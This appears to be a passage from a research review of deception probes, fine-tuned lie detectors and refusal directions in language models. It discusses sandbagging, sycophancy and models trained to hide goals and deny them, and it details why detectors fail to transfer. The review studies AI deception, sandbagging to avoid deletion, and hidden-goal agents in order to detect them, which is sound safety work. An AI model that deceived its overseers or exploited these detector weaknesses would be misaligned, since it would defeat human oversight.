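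These results do not contradict Apollo's, because the two designs differ in at least three ways. Apollo trained on instructed pairs, whereas the August test trained on the deception scenarios themselves. Apollo also used a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, and that model had written the replies, while the smaller models only read them. A model that reads someone else's lie need not intend to deceive, so there may be less for a probe to detect.

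Other experiments help separate these differences. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on Apollo's instructed pairs using Gemma 2 9B, which wrote its own replies. The probe's AUROC on sandbagging was 0.518, near chance. So Apollo's training data did not make the probe transfer in a smaller model, although the ranking was no longer reversed.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. Accuracy was at chance in 1.5-billion-parameter models and 70 to 80 per cent in models with more than 7 billion parameters. But the August test's probes worked well even in a 1-billion-parameter model when trained and tested on the same dataset, so small models can contain usable information.

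A probe can rank deceptive text well even when another model wrote it. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents under pressure, replayed transcripts from Google's Gemini through GLM-4.7-Flash. A probe on GLM-4.7-Flash's activations detected falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. This result does not show whether training on a model's own lies helps.

The pipeline can matter as much as the model. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained a probe on role-play and tested it on sandbagging. Their AUROC in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the August test. They used layer 15, while the August test used a layer just over a quarter of the way through the model. The two pipelines also scaled activations differently. The layer may explain the difference in AUROC, as it did for truth probes on negated statements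 in the same model, but nobody has tested this by varying only the layer.

### How answer format may reverse the ranking

The role-play dataset contains free-form dialogue, while the sandbagging replies answer multiple-choice questions in a fixed layout, with the reasoning and answer between tags. The ranking would reverse if the probe relied on a stylistic feature of deceptive role-play replies that, in the sandbagging dataset, is more common in honest replies.

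Subject matter is another likely nuisance feature. In the 912 sandbagging examples the researcher used in a follow-up, most deceptive replies concern hazardous knowledge, and most honest ones concern general knowledge. Scoring each example only by which question set it came from gave an AUROC of 0.946. Probes trained on sandbagging may therefore have learned to recognise dangerous subjects, which could explain why they scored 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out examples in every model, including the smallest.

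The follow-up tested the effect of format more directly in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researcher replaced each sandbagging reply with a fixed sentence that gave the same answer, then scored both versions with probes trained on role-play. One probe used the average activation over the whole reply, and the other used only the average over the last four tokens.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC on original replies | AUROC on fixed sentences |
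|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The fixed sentence removed much of the reversal when the probe used the whole reply, but introduced a reversal when it used only the last four tokens. Removing just the tags had made little difference in earlier tests. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which text is averaged, but these results don't isolate format as the cause. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had justified the label, so it is unclear whether examples labeled deceptive were still deceptive. None of the four combinations would make a useful detector.

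### Different instructions for different kinds of deception

Sandbagging was not the only weak point of Apollo's recipe in a smaller model. Natarajan and colleagues tested it on ten sets of scenarios, and the AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. They then replaced the general instructions to be honest or deceptive with 16 more specific pairs, each for one type of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or white lies. Some of the results come from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie:

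| Test set | General pair | Best specific pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game, where the prompt tells the model to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The activations contained more information than any of these probes used. Probes trained directly on each target set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, although some of them may have relied on nuisance features, as the sandbagging probes may have.

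The last column depends on target labels, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best pair separately for each set. A pair picked using half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance, so the choice was not just luck. But a developer without labels could not make it. The best single pair, which they chose using small labelled samples from three of the sets, raised the mean only to 0.721.

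Knowing the type of deception in advance can partly replace labels. Natarajan and colleagues generated test scenarios for each of 16 types of deception and applied all the probes to them. The probe for the matching type beat the general probe for 12 of the types and ranked among the best three for 8. This helps a developer who knows which type of deception to look for, but is less useful when a model may deceive in an unexpected way.

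Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instruction explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.5 per cent for the set of facts that followed it and 2.7 per cent for the layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction explained 71.0 per cent. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. A less encouraging explanation is that the probes partly detect the character that each instruction assigns to the model.

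The general probe's false alarms fit this second explanation. In one scenario, the model spoke for Boeing and truthfully answered a question about faults in an aircraft's software. The general probe classed the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies classed it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The general probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

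An earlier test of a similar probe on Mistral-7B found false alarms on fiction and on correct answers to coding and reasoning questions. Adding fiction to the honest training examples stopped the false alarms on fiction, but this correction did not transfer to the reasoning questions.

### Perfect transfer with a fixed template

Probes seem to transfer much better when the lies in both datasets are produced the same way. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. The probes had an AUROC of 1.0 in all six transfers from one subject to another.

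Every lie in this experiment followed the same role-play instruction, which introduced a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. A probe could separate the classes perfectly by detecting the game. The AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, including the early ones, as one would expect if a simple difference in the prompts were enough to separate the classes. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe could be detecting the game and proposes training on one way of eliciting lies and testing on another.

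Nyoma's experiment changed the topic but kept the template, the most obvious nuisance feature. In a separate test, Nyoma changed both the model and the way of eliciting lies, and the mean AUROC was 0.821, compared with 0.933 when only the model family changed. This suggests that something besides the template can transfer, though less reliably.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, kept the basic prompt layout constant but varied whether deception was instructed or spontaneous. Every prompt gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a scenario and a true fact, followed by a related question. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive. In the spontaneous version, it only gave the model an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether the reply was deceptive.

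A probe trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Developers would usually need transfer from instructed to spontaneous deception, which is also the direction Apollo used. The best AUROC in that direction was 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also finds the more obvious ones. The judge's noisier labels may also have made the probe rely less on features of one setting.

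These figures are far better than those from the small models, but the experiment changed less about the prompts. It therefore cannot show whether the improvement comes from the larger model or the constant layout.

Steering also transferred, but this time directions from instructed deception had the advantage. They generally steered spontaneous replies better than directions from spontaneous deception steered instructed replies. The most effective directions came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.604. Choosing the steering position by probe AUROC would therefore have ruled out the best one.

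### Good rankings with unusable thresholds

Luikham also trained a probe to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. When trained on instructed examples and tested on spontaneous replies, it correctly classified 99.5 per cent of honest replies but only 16.4 per cent of fabrications and 39.3 per cent of omissions, labelling far too few replies as deceptive.

In other models, probes instead flag many truthful replies as deceptive. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* concerns Chinese models that give false answers about politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, without being told to lie. A probe for Qwen3-32B, trained on instructed pairs like Apollo's, caught 85.7 per cent of the untruthful replies but also flagged 43.0 per cent of the truthful ones. Asking the model to classify the replies caught 80.9 per cent of the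 untruthful ones and wrongly flagged 8.3 per cent of the truthful ones.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem with detectors trained on MASK and used on the DolusChat dataset. Transfer was reasonably effective in Llama models. In Qwen models, detectors set to catch 90 per cent of lies also flagged more than 30 per cent of truthful replies. A different threshold could reduce these false alarms only if the detectors missed more lies.

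The *AgentDecept* probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 per cent of the falsified transcripts at a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of neutral turns, it caught 18.9 per cent.

### Four explanations for the failures

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tried to find out why deception probes fail, using Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. On clean data the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Transfer between kinds of deception also failed, with AUROCs as low as 0.147. Kumar compared four hypotheses about what the probes detect:

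- A single direction that represents deception.
- A subspace, in which deception occupies several dimensions.
- A convex cone, in which deceptive activations are mixtures of a few basic directions, all with positive weights.
- Entropy, meaning the model's uncertainty about its next token, which might rise when it lies.

The entropy hypothesis failed. The correlation between entropy and the probe's scores was at most 0.454, and removing the part of the signal predictable from entropy changed the AUROC by at most 0.004.

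Kumar tested the hypotheses about dimensions using *principal components*, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. With one component, the AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.80. Using five or more recovered the signal, even though no subspace was statistically significant within a single kind of deception. Kumar concludes that the information is spread over many weak features.

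Kumar therefore rejects the single-direction hypothesis. But a linear probe uses a single direction, and linear probes were nearly perfect on the clean data. The results show that the direction that separates a dataset is not simply the one along which activations vary most, and that a direction found on one kind of deception does not transfer to other kinds.

A probe could also fail to transfer because the best layer for the source dataset is not the best one for the target. Kumar tested this and attributed the failures to the directions rather than the choice of layer. Kumar had too few usable sandbagging examples to include in the comparison, so it does not show why the results for Llama-3.1-8B differed so much.

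Failures caused by changes of style were easier to fix. When Kumar added several styles to the training data, the mean AUROC on styles not seen in training was 0.979 to 0.983. This worked in both the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models, so Kumar attributes the apparent fragility of probes in larger models to narrow training data. When the training styles vary, style predicts the label less well, so a probe is less likely to rely on it. The new styles still accompanied the same kind of deception, though, so the result doesn't show whether the probes would work on a different kind.

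### Selecting components that should transfer

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, trained small neural networks to detect lies from the activations of four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Giving these probes access to more layers did not always improve their performance on kinds of lie that were absent from the training data, possibly because extra layers can also add nuisance features.

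Yoo and Skapars tried the opposite approach and restricted what the probe could use. Their source was Apollo's role-play dataset, and their targets were sandbagging and two versions of the insider-trading scenario, called Report and Confirm. Their method has five steps:

1. Run Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the role-play examples and average the layer-15 activations over each reply. Rescale every entry to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over these examples.
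2. Compute the principal components and keep the 100 along which the activations vary most.
3. For each component, collect the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. Have a language model describe the difference in words.
4. Have a language model judge, on a scale from 1 to 10, how well the described contrast should generalise. No component scored above 6, so Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.
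5. Project the activations onto those 19 components and fit a logistic regression on the role-play labels.

If x is the rescaled activation, uⱼ is a selected component and wⱼ is the weight that the regression gives it, the score is

score = Σ wⱼ(uⱼ · x) + b

where the sum runs over the selected components and b is the offset. This equals the dot product of x with Σ wⱼuⱼ, plus b, so the result is still an ordinary linear probe with a single direction. The selection only prevents that direction from using the other components. In the earlier example of a probe that relied on format, it would amount to deleting the entry for format before fitting.

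To see how much improvement was possible, Yoo and Skapars also built an "oracle" that used target labels to choose components. Starting with none, it repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on a set of target examples. They still fitted its weights on role-play, and they tested it on target examples not used for selection. It needed only 8 to 15 components on average.

| Target | All activations | Judge's components | Oracle |
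|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, Report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On Report, the ordinary probe scored 0.706, the judge's selection 0.881 and the oracle 0.929, so the judge's selection closed 78 per cent of the gap between the ordinary probe and the oracle. On sandbagging it closed 25 per cent. Confirm was uninformative because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, leaving little room for improvement.

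The judge saw no target data, and the final probe used no target labels. Labels from other domains influenced the setup indirectly, because Yoo and Skapars chose layer 15 based on Ying and colleagues' earlier transfer results. But the ordinary probe used the same layer, so this choice cannot explain the judge's advantage over it.

Simpler ways of choosing components did not work. The 19 components with the most variation did much worse than those the judge chose on both Report and sandbagging. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe gave about the same transfer as using all the activations, which suggests the probe relied most on features specific to role-play. Even choosing those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the target gave an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging. A component can separate the target classes well and still get the wrong weight from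 the role-play data.

The oracle selected components separately for each target, so its results show that role-play data can support a good probe for each target, but not that one probe would work for all of them. Only five components were selected for more than one target. Three of those five were among the judge's 19 components, which is some evidence that the descriptions identify more widely useful features.

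The role-play labels don't show which features belong to deception and which belong to the dataset, so the method relies on the judge's opinion. That opinion is an assumption of the kind a selection diagram would make explicit, and it can be wrong. The descriptions come only from role-play examples, so the judge has no information about how a component behaves on multiple-choice answers. This may be why the method helped much less on sandbagging, whose format differs most from role-play.

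## Whether training on a model's own lies improves transfer

Apollo trained its probe on true statements that researchers inserted as the model's replies, so the model neither wrote the words nor chose to deceive anyone. This may explain the failures on other datasets. The probes may have learned how activations look when a model reads or acts out deception, which may differ from how they look when it chooses to lie. If so, detectors trained on a model's own lies should transfer better.

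A lie can be called a model's own because the model wrote it or because the model lied without being instructed to. An experiment can vary these two conditions separately.

### Lies the model wrote and lies it chose to tell

If the lies in a dataset come from one model and the honest replies from another, a detector can succeed by recognising which model wrote each reply. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found this in text-only sandbagging detectors in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. The detectors caught 89 per cent of cases when the data mixed several models, but 2 per cent when a single model had written everything.

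The source of the examples seems to matter more for some concepts than for others. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) cites a study by Kirch and colleagues in which the effect of how a probe's training data was generated varied greatly by behaviour and was largest for behaviours defined by the intent of a reply rather than its surface form. Deception fits that description, because a lie and an honest mistake can use the same words.

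*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* nearly isolates the effect of who wrote the replies. People or other models wrote the replies in its DolusChat dataset. The researchers also had Llama models write truthful and deceptive replies to the same prompts, then trained and tested detectors on both sets of replies. Detectors trained on other writers' replies gave the most false alarms when tested on the model's own. In the 8-billion-parameter model, at thresholds that caught nearly every lie, these detectors flagged more than half of the truthful replies.

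But the best results came from training and testing on other writers' replies. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a detector trained on the model's own replies gave almost as many false alarms on other writers' text as a detector trained on other writers' text gave on the model's own replies. So matching the training text to the test text mattered more than who wrote the lies. This still favours training on the model's own text, because a deployed monitor is applied to that text. The two sets of replies also differed in other ways. The DolusChat replies are shorter and terser, and the Llama models lied only because they were prompted to.

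One Llama model wrote all the replies in Luikham's comparison, which isolates the effect of choosing to lie. The probe trained on spontaneous deception did somewhat better on spontaneous replies than the probe trained on instructed deception. For fabrication, the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52, far above the chance level of 0.01. The model's own choice to lie made a measurable difference here, but most of the signal was common to both settings.

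### Detectors fine-tuned on lies from 12 settings

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested the hypothesis on many more kinds of lie. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models in 12 settings. They established each lie in stages:

1. Ask a question neutrally and record the answer as the model's belief.
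2. Ask it again under pressure, such as a threat or a role with a reason to lie.
3. Treat a conflicting answer as a possible lie, and challenge the model to see whether it persists.
4. Give GPT-5 the transcript and the ground truth, and have it decide whether the model lied.

The settings covered several kinds of behaviour:

- Factual lies. A model acting as a publicist denies a client's real criminal conviction. These scenarios come from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which separates honesty, meaning saying what one believes, from accuracy, meaning believing what is true.
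- Role-play, also from MASK. A spokesperson for an invented drug company blames a recall on packaging to hide possible contamination.
- Sandbagging. A chess program faces deletion if its rating rises too high, and chooses a bad move.
- Unfaithful explanations. Earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the correct option. It then picks a starred wrong answer and justifies it without mentioning the star.
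- Sycophancy. The model abandons its stated belief to agree with the user. In a variant called self-sycophancy, it judges a message differently when the message appears to be its own.

Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer whether the assistant had lied. They trained on half of the lie types, with about 5,000 examples for each, and tested on the other half. On the lie types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Most of the gain came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets did not improve transfer.

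Detectors transferred better between settings that looked similar. Those trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others. Training on cases where a model denied being able to handle pictures made of text characters helped with sandbagging in chess, where the model also claims it can't do something. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play, and detectors trained on other kinds of lies almost never recognised sandbagging.

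These results show that training on a model's own lies is not enough for transfer to new kinds of lie. The results leave open whether it helps, because Hopkins and colleagues did not train matching detectors on lies from another source in the same scenarios. Their data were also not purely spontaneous, since they told the model to lie in some debate scenarios and added some existing off-policy data.

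Another nuisance feature may remain even when the model writes every reply. In the published chess example, the lie follows a threat of deletion, while the honest reply follows a prompt that describes a strong player. In the published example of an unfaithful explanation, only the dishonest version contains a star. If the rest of the data follow this pattern, a detector can score well by recognising the pressure to lie, which differs between settings.

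### What fine-tuned detectors can show about probes

The detectors in this experiment are fine-tuned language models, not directions. Fine-tuning can change the activations and combine them in complicated ways, whereas a linear probe leaves them unchanged and reads them along a single direction. The detectors' failure therefore does not rule out a direction for lying that works across settings. A probe might even transfer better, because it has fewer ways to fit features specific to the training examples. Hopkins and colleagues accept that methods based on internal representations may do better, but they expect those methods to have generalisation problems too.

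A probe trained on the same examples could rely on the same signs of pressure, and any disagreement about what counts as a lie would affect it too.

### Whether the labels refer to one concept

Smith and colleagues doubt that behaviours like these should be grouped together. Adapting a scheme from research on animals, they distinguish three levels of deception. A stick insect deceives passively, through the shape of its body. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have a conditioned response, because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Only the bluff is strategic, and Smith and colleagues expect the simpler kinds to rely on separate mechanisms inside a model. If so, there would be no reason to expect a probe trained on one kind to detect another.

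On this view, sycophancy may be a conditioned response to a user's opinion, while sandbagging to avoid deletion looks more strategic. A role-playing model may not be deceiving anyone, and a model that gives an unfaithful explanation may lack information about the real cause of its answer. Sycophancy itself may be too broad a category, since *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) finds that agreeing with a user's false claim and flattering the user do not function as a single behaviour.

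Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, counts any statement that the model believes to be false as a lie, regardless of intent. Its six scenarios cover lies elicited by prompts and lies learned in training. Two established kinds of detector, one of them Apollo's probe, performed near chance in many of its settings, according to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026).

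The narrower definition still requires researchers to know what the model believes. In an early version of one Liars' Bench scenario, the model was given a question about viruses, told that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and required to reply with a single letter. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model normally knew the right one. When Smith and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 27B, it often gave a wrong letter and then explained that this was deliberate. It seems to have been trying to refuse within the required format rather than to deceive. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the scenario, but Cooney and colleagues still report wrong labels in it.

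Hopkins and colleagues ran into the same problem. They first labelled examples by simple signs, such as whether the model agreed with the user more often after the user stated an opinion. GPT-5 then reviewed the labels and changed about 25 per cent of them overall, and 46 per cent of those for self-sycophancy. Models sometimes change their answers at random, and the original method counted every random change towards the user's opinion as sycophancy.

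The revised labels are also uncertain. Hopkins and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model knows to be false, but they told GPT-5 to judge only the content and not to infer intent. The definitions they gave it also included omissions, exaggerations and half-truths. They compared GPT-5's labels with those of one human annotator on about ten examples per category. The two agreed on all the sycophancy examples but on only 70 per cent of the unfaithful explanations.

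### How a change of label defeats a perfect direction

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) gives a formula for a detector's expected performance when some labels are wrong. For a detector that scores every real lie above every honest reply, the formula implies

AUROC = (1 + π − π′) / 2

where π is the share of real lies among examples labelled as lies, and π′ is the share of real lies among examples labelled honest. This assumes that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the detector's scores within each group.

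Suppose a direction separates real lies from honest replies perfectly and the source labels are correct, so its AUROC on the source is 1. In the target, an answer is labelled a lie if the model changed it after hearing the user's opinion. Out of every 100 changed answers, 40 contradict what the model believes and 60 are random variation, while all the examples labelled honest are honest. Then π = 0.4 and π′ = 0, so the AUROC falls to 0.70 even though the direction still separates real lies from honest replies perfectly.

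Random labelling mistakes alone are unlikely to explain the AUROCs that Hopkins and colleagues found on new lie types, although 0.70 is within their range. If a quarter of the labels in each class were wrong at random, no detector's expected AUROC could exceed 0.75, even on the lie types it was trained on. The fine-tuned detectors reached 0.95 on those types, so the mistakes left after GPT-5's review must be few, or regular enough for a detector to learn. Regular mistakes are worse for transfer, because a detector that learns the rule behind them in one setting will apply it in another where it may not hold.

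### Why the detectors may have failed

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the reasons for its own answer. In the star setting, one process might select the starred option while another writes the explanation without information about the star. The model would then be confabulating, and training could not teach it to report a cause it cannot detect. As evidence, they note that models judged transcripts better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. However, the simplest question about the model's own lies required a single-letter answer, while the question about another AI allowed a written analysis before the score. The extra reasoning could account for some of the difference.

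They next suggest that some lies are reflexes, in which case a sycophancy detector could learn only patterns of agreement. The unstable labels for self-sycophancy support this. The suggestion less clearly explains the failure on sandbagging, where GPT-5 and the human annotator agreed on nine in ten examples. But those lies could also be reflexes, since the judge did not assess intent.

The pressure might also change what the model believes, so that its second answer is sincere. Smith and colleagues found signs of this when they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it usually kept to that identity under questioning. In MASK scenarios, however, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again when told to stop role-playing. This suggests that it was playing a role more than changing its beliefs, at least about its identity.

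Playing a character does not by itself explain why a detector trained on factual lies failed to transfer to role-play, since the MASK factual scenarios also give the model a character. It may matter more whether the model already knows the truth or learns it from the prompt. The publicist's lie contradicts something the model knows about the world, while the drug company spokesperson lies about a recall that exists only in the prompt. A detector that compares replies with the model's general knowledge could therefore miss the spokesperson's lie even if it detects the publicist's.

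### Varied data from other writers

The most successful recent detectors were trained on data containing very few of the studied model's own lies. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Most of the models they studied had written none of these transcripts. Nearly all the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the labels do not depend on which model reads the transcript.

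Much of the dataset adds a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. Honest and dishonest conversations each appear with both "Yes" and "No" as the final reply. The probe therefore has to use the relation between the conversation and the reply, since neither is enough on its own. Hollinsworth and colleagues also added text by other writers to the sources that include a model's own lies, so that authorship would not reveal the label.

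The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, where agents secretly pursue a task the user did not request. The agents wrote these transcripts, so the probe transferred from other writers' text to the model's own. Performance was still improving at the full training set size of about 153,000 examples. Some of the probes were small neural networks, but averaging linear probes from several layers did almost as well on most of the larger models. The gap was wider on Kimi K3, where the linear probes reached 0.89 and the best networks reached 0.98.

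Checkervarty's results help explain why the variety of training examples could matter more than whether the model wrote them. For each kind of example, about 7 to 11 generated samples of that kind gave a probe half of its possible improvement. How well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others depended on the concept. The median AUROC on other kinds was 0.98 for high-stakes conversations, but 0.80 for whether a reply follows the user's instructions. With real samples the figures were 0.87 and 0.59. Failures to follow instructions include needless refusals and contradictions of a supplied document, which have little in common. If lies are similarly varied, thousands more examples of one kind will add little. Hopkins and colleagues combined several kinds without success, but had far fewer sources than the 28 in FIBS.

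### Lies that the transcript does not reveal

SHADE-Arena transcripts often contain visible evidence of the hidden task. A harder test uses models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and true from another. Cooney and colleagues built 13 such models. They argue that many earlier models of this kind may not have been lying, because a model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. To check what their models believed, they tested behaviour outside the training data. For example, they asked a model that supposedly believed the user was a woman to translate a sentence whose French grammar depends on the speaker's gender.

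Training a probe on the model's own replies, at the point where it answers whether it has just lied, did not raise AUROC above that of Apollo's recipe. On lies elicited by a prompt, the AUROC was 0.87 for this probe and 0.91 for Apollo's recipe. On lies that came from training, both fell to 0.75. The probe trained on the model's own replies did better only at a fixed threshold, where its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) was 0.65, compared with 0.52 for Apollo's recipe.

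Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on seven models from the same collection and one model of their own. The median AUROC was 0.908, and the probes scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. This suggests that varied training data can make up for having almost no lies by the model itself. But the probes were also more complex than Cooney and colleagues', and the test kept only lies that another system could identify from the model's written reasoning.

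The lowest AUROC, 0.63, came from a model trained to underperform in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has this goal when asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 after they put an example of the behaviour in the conversation, but the example also gave the model evidence that its denial was false. Cooney and colleagues had found that models trained this way reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new mathematics questions. A model could do this without recalling it when questioned, but if researchers revise their account of what the model believes whenever a probe fails, no result could count against the probe.

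### Asking the model instead

Asking larger models whether a transcript contained a lie often worked better than using the fine-tuned detectors. In Hopkins and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.46 to 0.80 for Gemma 3 27B before fine-tuning. These scores may partly measure agreement between large models, because GPT-5 produced the labels by reading the same transcripts. Some of the lies were also easy to spot from the text, including those in the debates where the prompt told the model to lie.

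Asking a model whether it answered truthfully can help detect lies when the transcript offers no such clues. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the models with hidden goals this question and compared the probability of an admission with that of a denial. The median AUROC was 0.913, about the same as for their probe. This comparison can work even if a model always denies having a goal, because an admission may still be slightly more probable when the denial is false.

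On SHADE-Arena, however, the best probe for each of the three largest agents caught more of the hidden activity than this kind of self-report did, at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of innocent steps. These probes also did better than Kimi K3 did when it read the transcripts, and they cost far less to run. Hopkins and colleagues found that models sometimes defended their lies when questioned in a chat. Having a larger model read the transcript avoids relying on the tested model's own answer, but a developer testing its most capable model has no larger model to use.

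## Refusal directions across reasons for refusing

Chat models refuse some requests because they are harmful and others because the model lacks the knowledge or ability to fulfil them. They also refuse harmless requests by mistake, which researchers call *over-refusal*. All these refusals often begin with the same apology, so a direction found with one kind might also transfer to the others.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied refusals of harmful requests in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). At each layer and each token position between the user's message and the model's reply, they subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless instructions from the mean on 128 harmful ones. From these candidate directions, they kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate instructions. Adding it at one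 layer made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model, asked for the health benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous. They also found that refusal of harmful requests largely depends on this direction.

The models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered most of the harmless ones, so the direction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture. The reply about yoga suggests that harm is at least part of it, because the model called yoga dangerous instead of just declining. Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately. A direction that partly represents harm may not work for refusals unrelated to harm.

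### The same reason on new benchmarks

A refusal direction can work on harmful requests from datasets that were not used to find it. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, computed refusal directions from 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts in the WildJailbreak dataset, then steered Mistral-7B on two other benchmarks, JailbreakBench and XSTest.

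Kim and Han compared a direction from Mistral's own activations with an average of directions from four other models. Activations in different models have different lengths and no common axes, so Kim and Han described each direction by its cosine similarity to its own model's activations on 300 reference prompts. They averaged these descriptions and used Mistral's activations on the same prompts to convert the average into a vector for Mistral.

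| Direction added | JailbreakBench, strength 0 to 5 | XSTest, strength 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's own | 0.33 to 0.54 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| Average from other models | 0.33 to 0.65 | 0.86 to 1.00 |
| Random | 0.33 to 0.47 | 0.86 to 0.88 |

Both refusal directions raised the refusal rate on both benchmarks. Kim and Han report larger increases for the averaged direction, 0.43 and 0.46, because they measure from a strength of −5 instead of 0. On JailbreakBench, a random direction produced two thirds of the increase that Mistral's own direction did, so disturbing the model in any way may account for much of that increase. The averaged direction provides better evidence of transfer because it beat the random one by 18 points on JailbreakBench and 12 on XSTest.

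The "refusal rate" here is the share of replies that a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged safe. An irrelevant or incoherent reply can count as safe, which may explain some of the random direction's effect. The measure also cannot detect over-refusal, because needless refusals count as safe.

Kim and Han also trained classifiers on all but one model to separate harmful from benign prompts, then tested them on the remaining model. Across four model families, the AUROC averaged 0.96 on XSTest and 0.81 on JailbreakBench. They attribute the lower figure partly to borderline prompts among JailbreakBench's benign examples, such as a request for a story about a heroin user. In all these tests, the dataset changed but the reason for refusing was still harm.

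### Directions for 11 kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, varied the reason for refusing. They computed refusal directions for 11 categories of prompt in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, using 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones per category. The categories include six on safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. They also include two on limits on what the model can do, such as questions that treat it as a person, and two on incomplete or unanswerable questions.

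Joad and colleagues label the remaining category over-refusal. But by their description of the data, its direction comes from XSTest's unsafe prompts and similar-sounding safe prompts, so it isn't a direction for mistaken refusals.

In Gemma, the directions for different categories of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The similarity was 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes, but only 0.13 between general safety refusals and incomplete questions. Directions from different samples of the same category had average similarities of 0.96 to 0.99, so small samples do not explain the low values.

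A cosine similarity near 0.5 is weaker evidence of a common refusal component than it seems, because 10 of the 11 directions use the same pool of benign prompts. Suppose the average activations for hate speech, incomplete questions and benign prompts formed an equilateral triangle. The directions from the benign average to the other two would be 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5. Two kinds of refusal with nothing in common could therefore produce this value.

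Steering provides better evidence that the kinds of refusal are related. Joad and colleagues added each direction while the models answered 200 prompts, half of which called for refusal. At the highest strength in Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least about 90 per cent of the prompts in each half. This result is weak evidence by itself, because any vector strong enough to make a model refuse everything would produce it.

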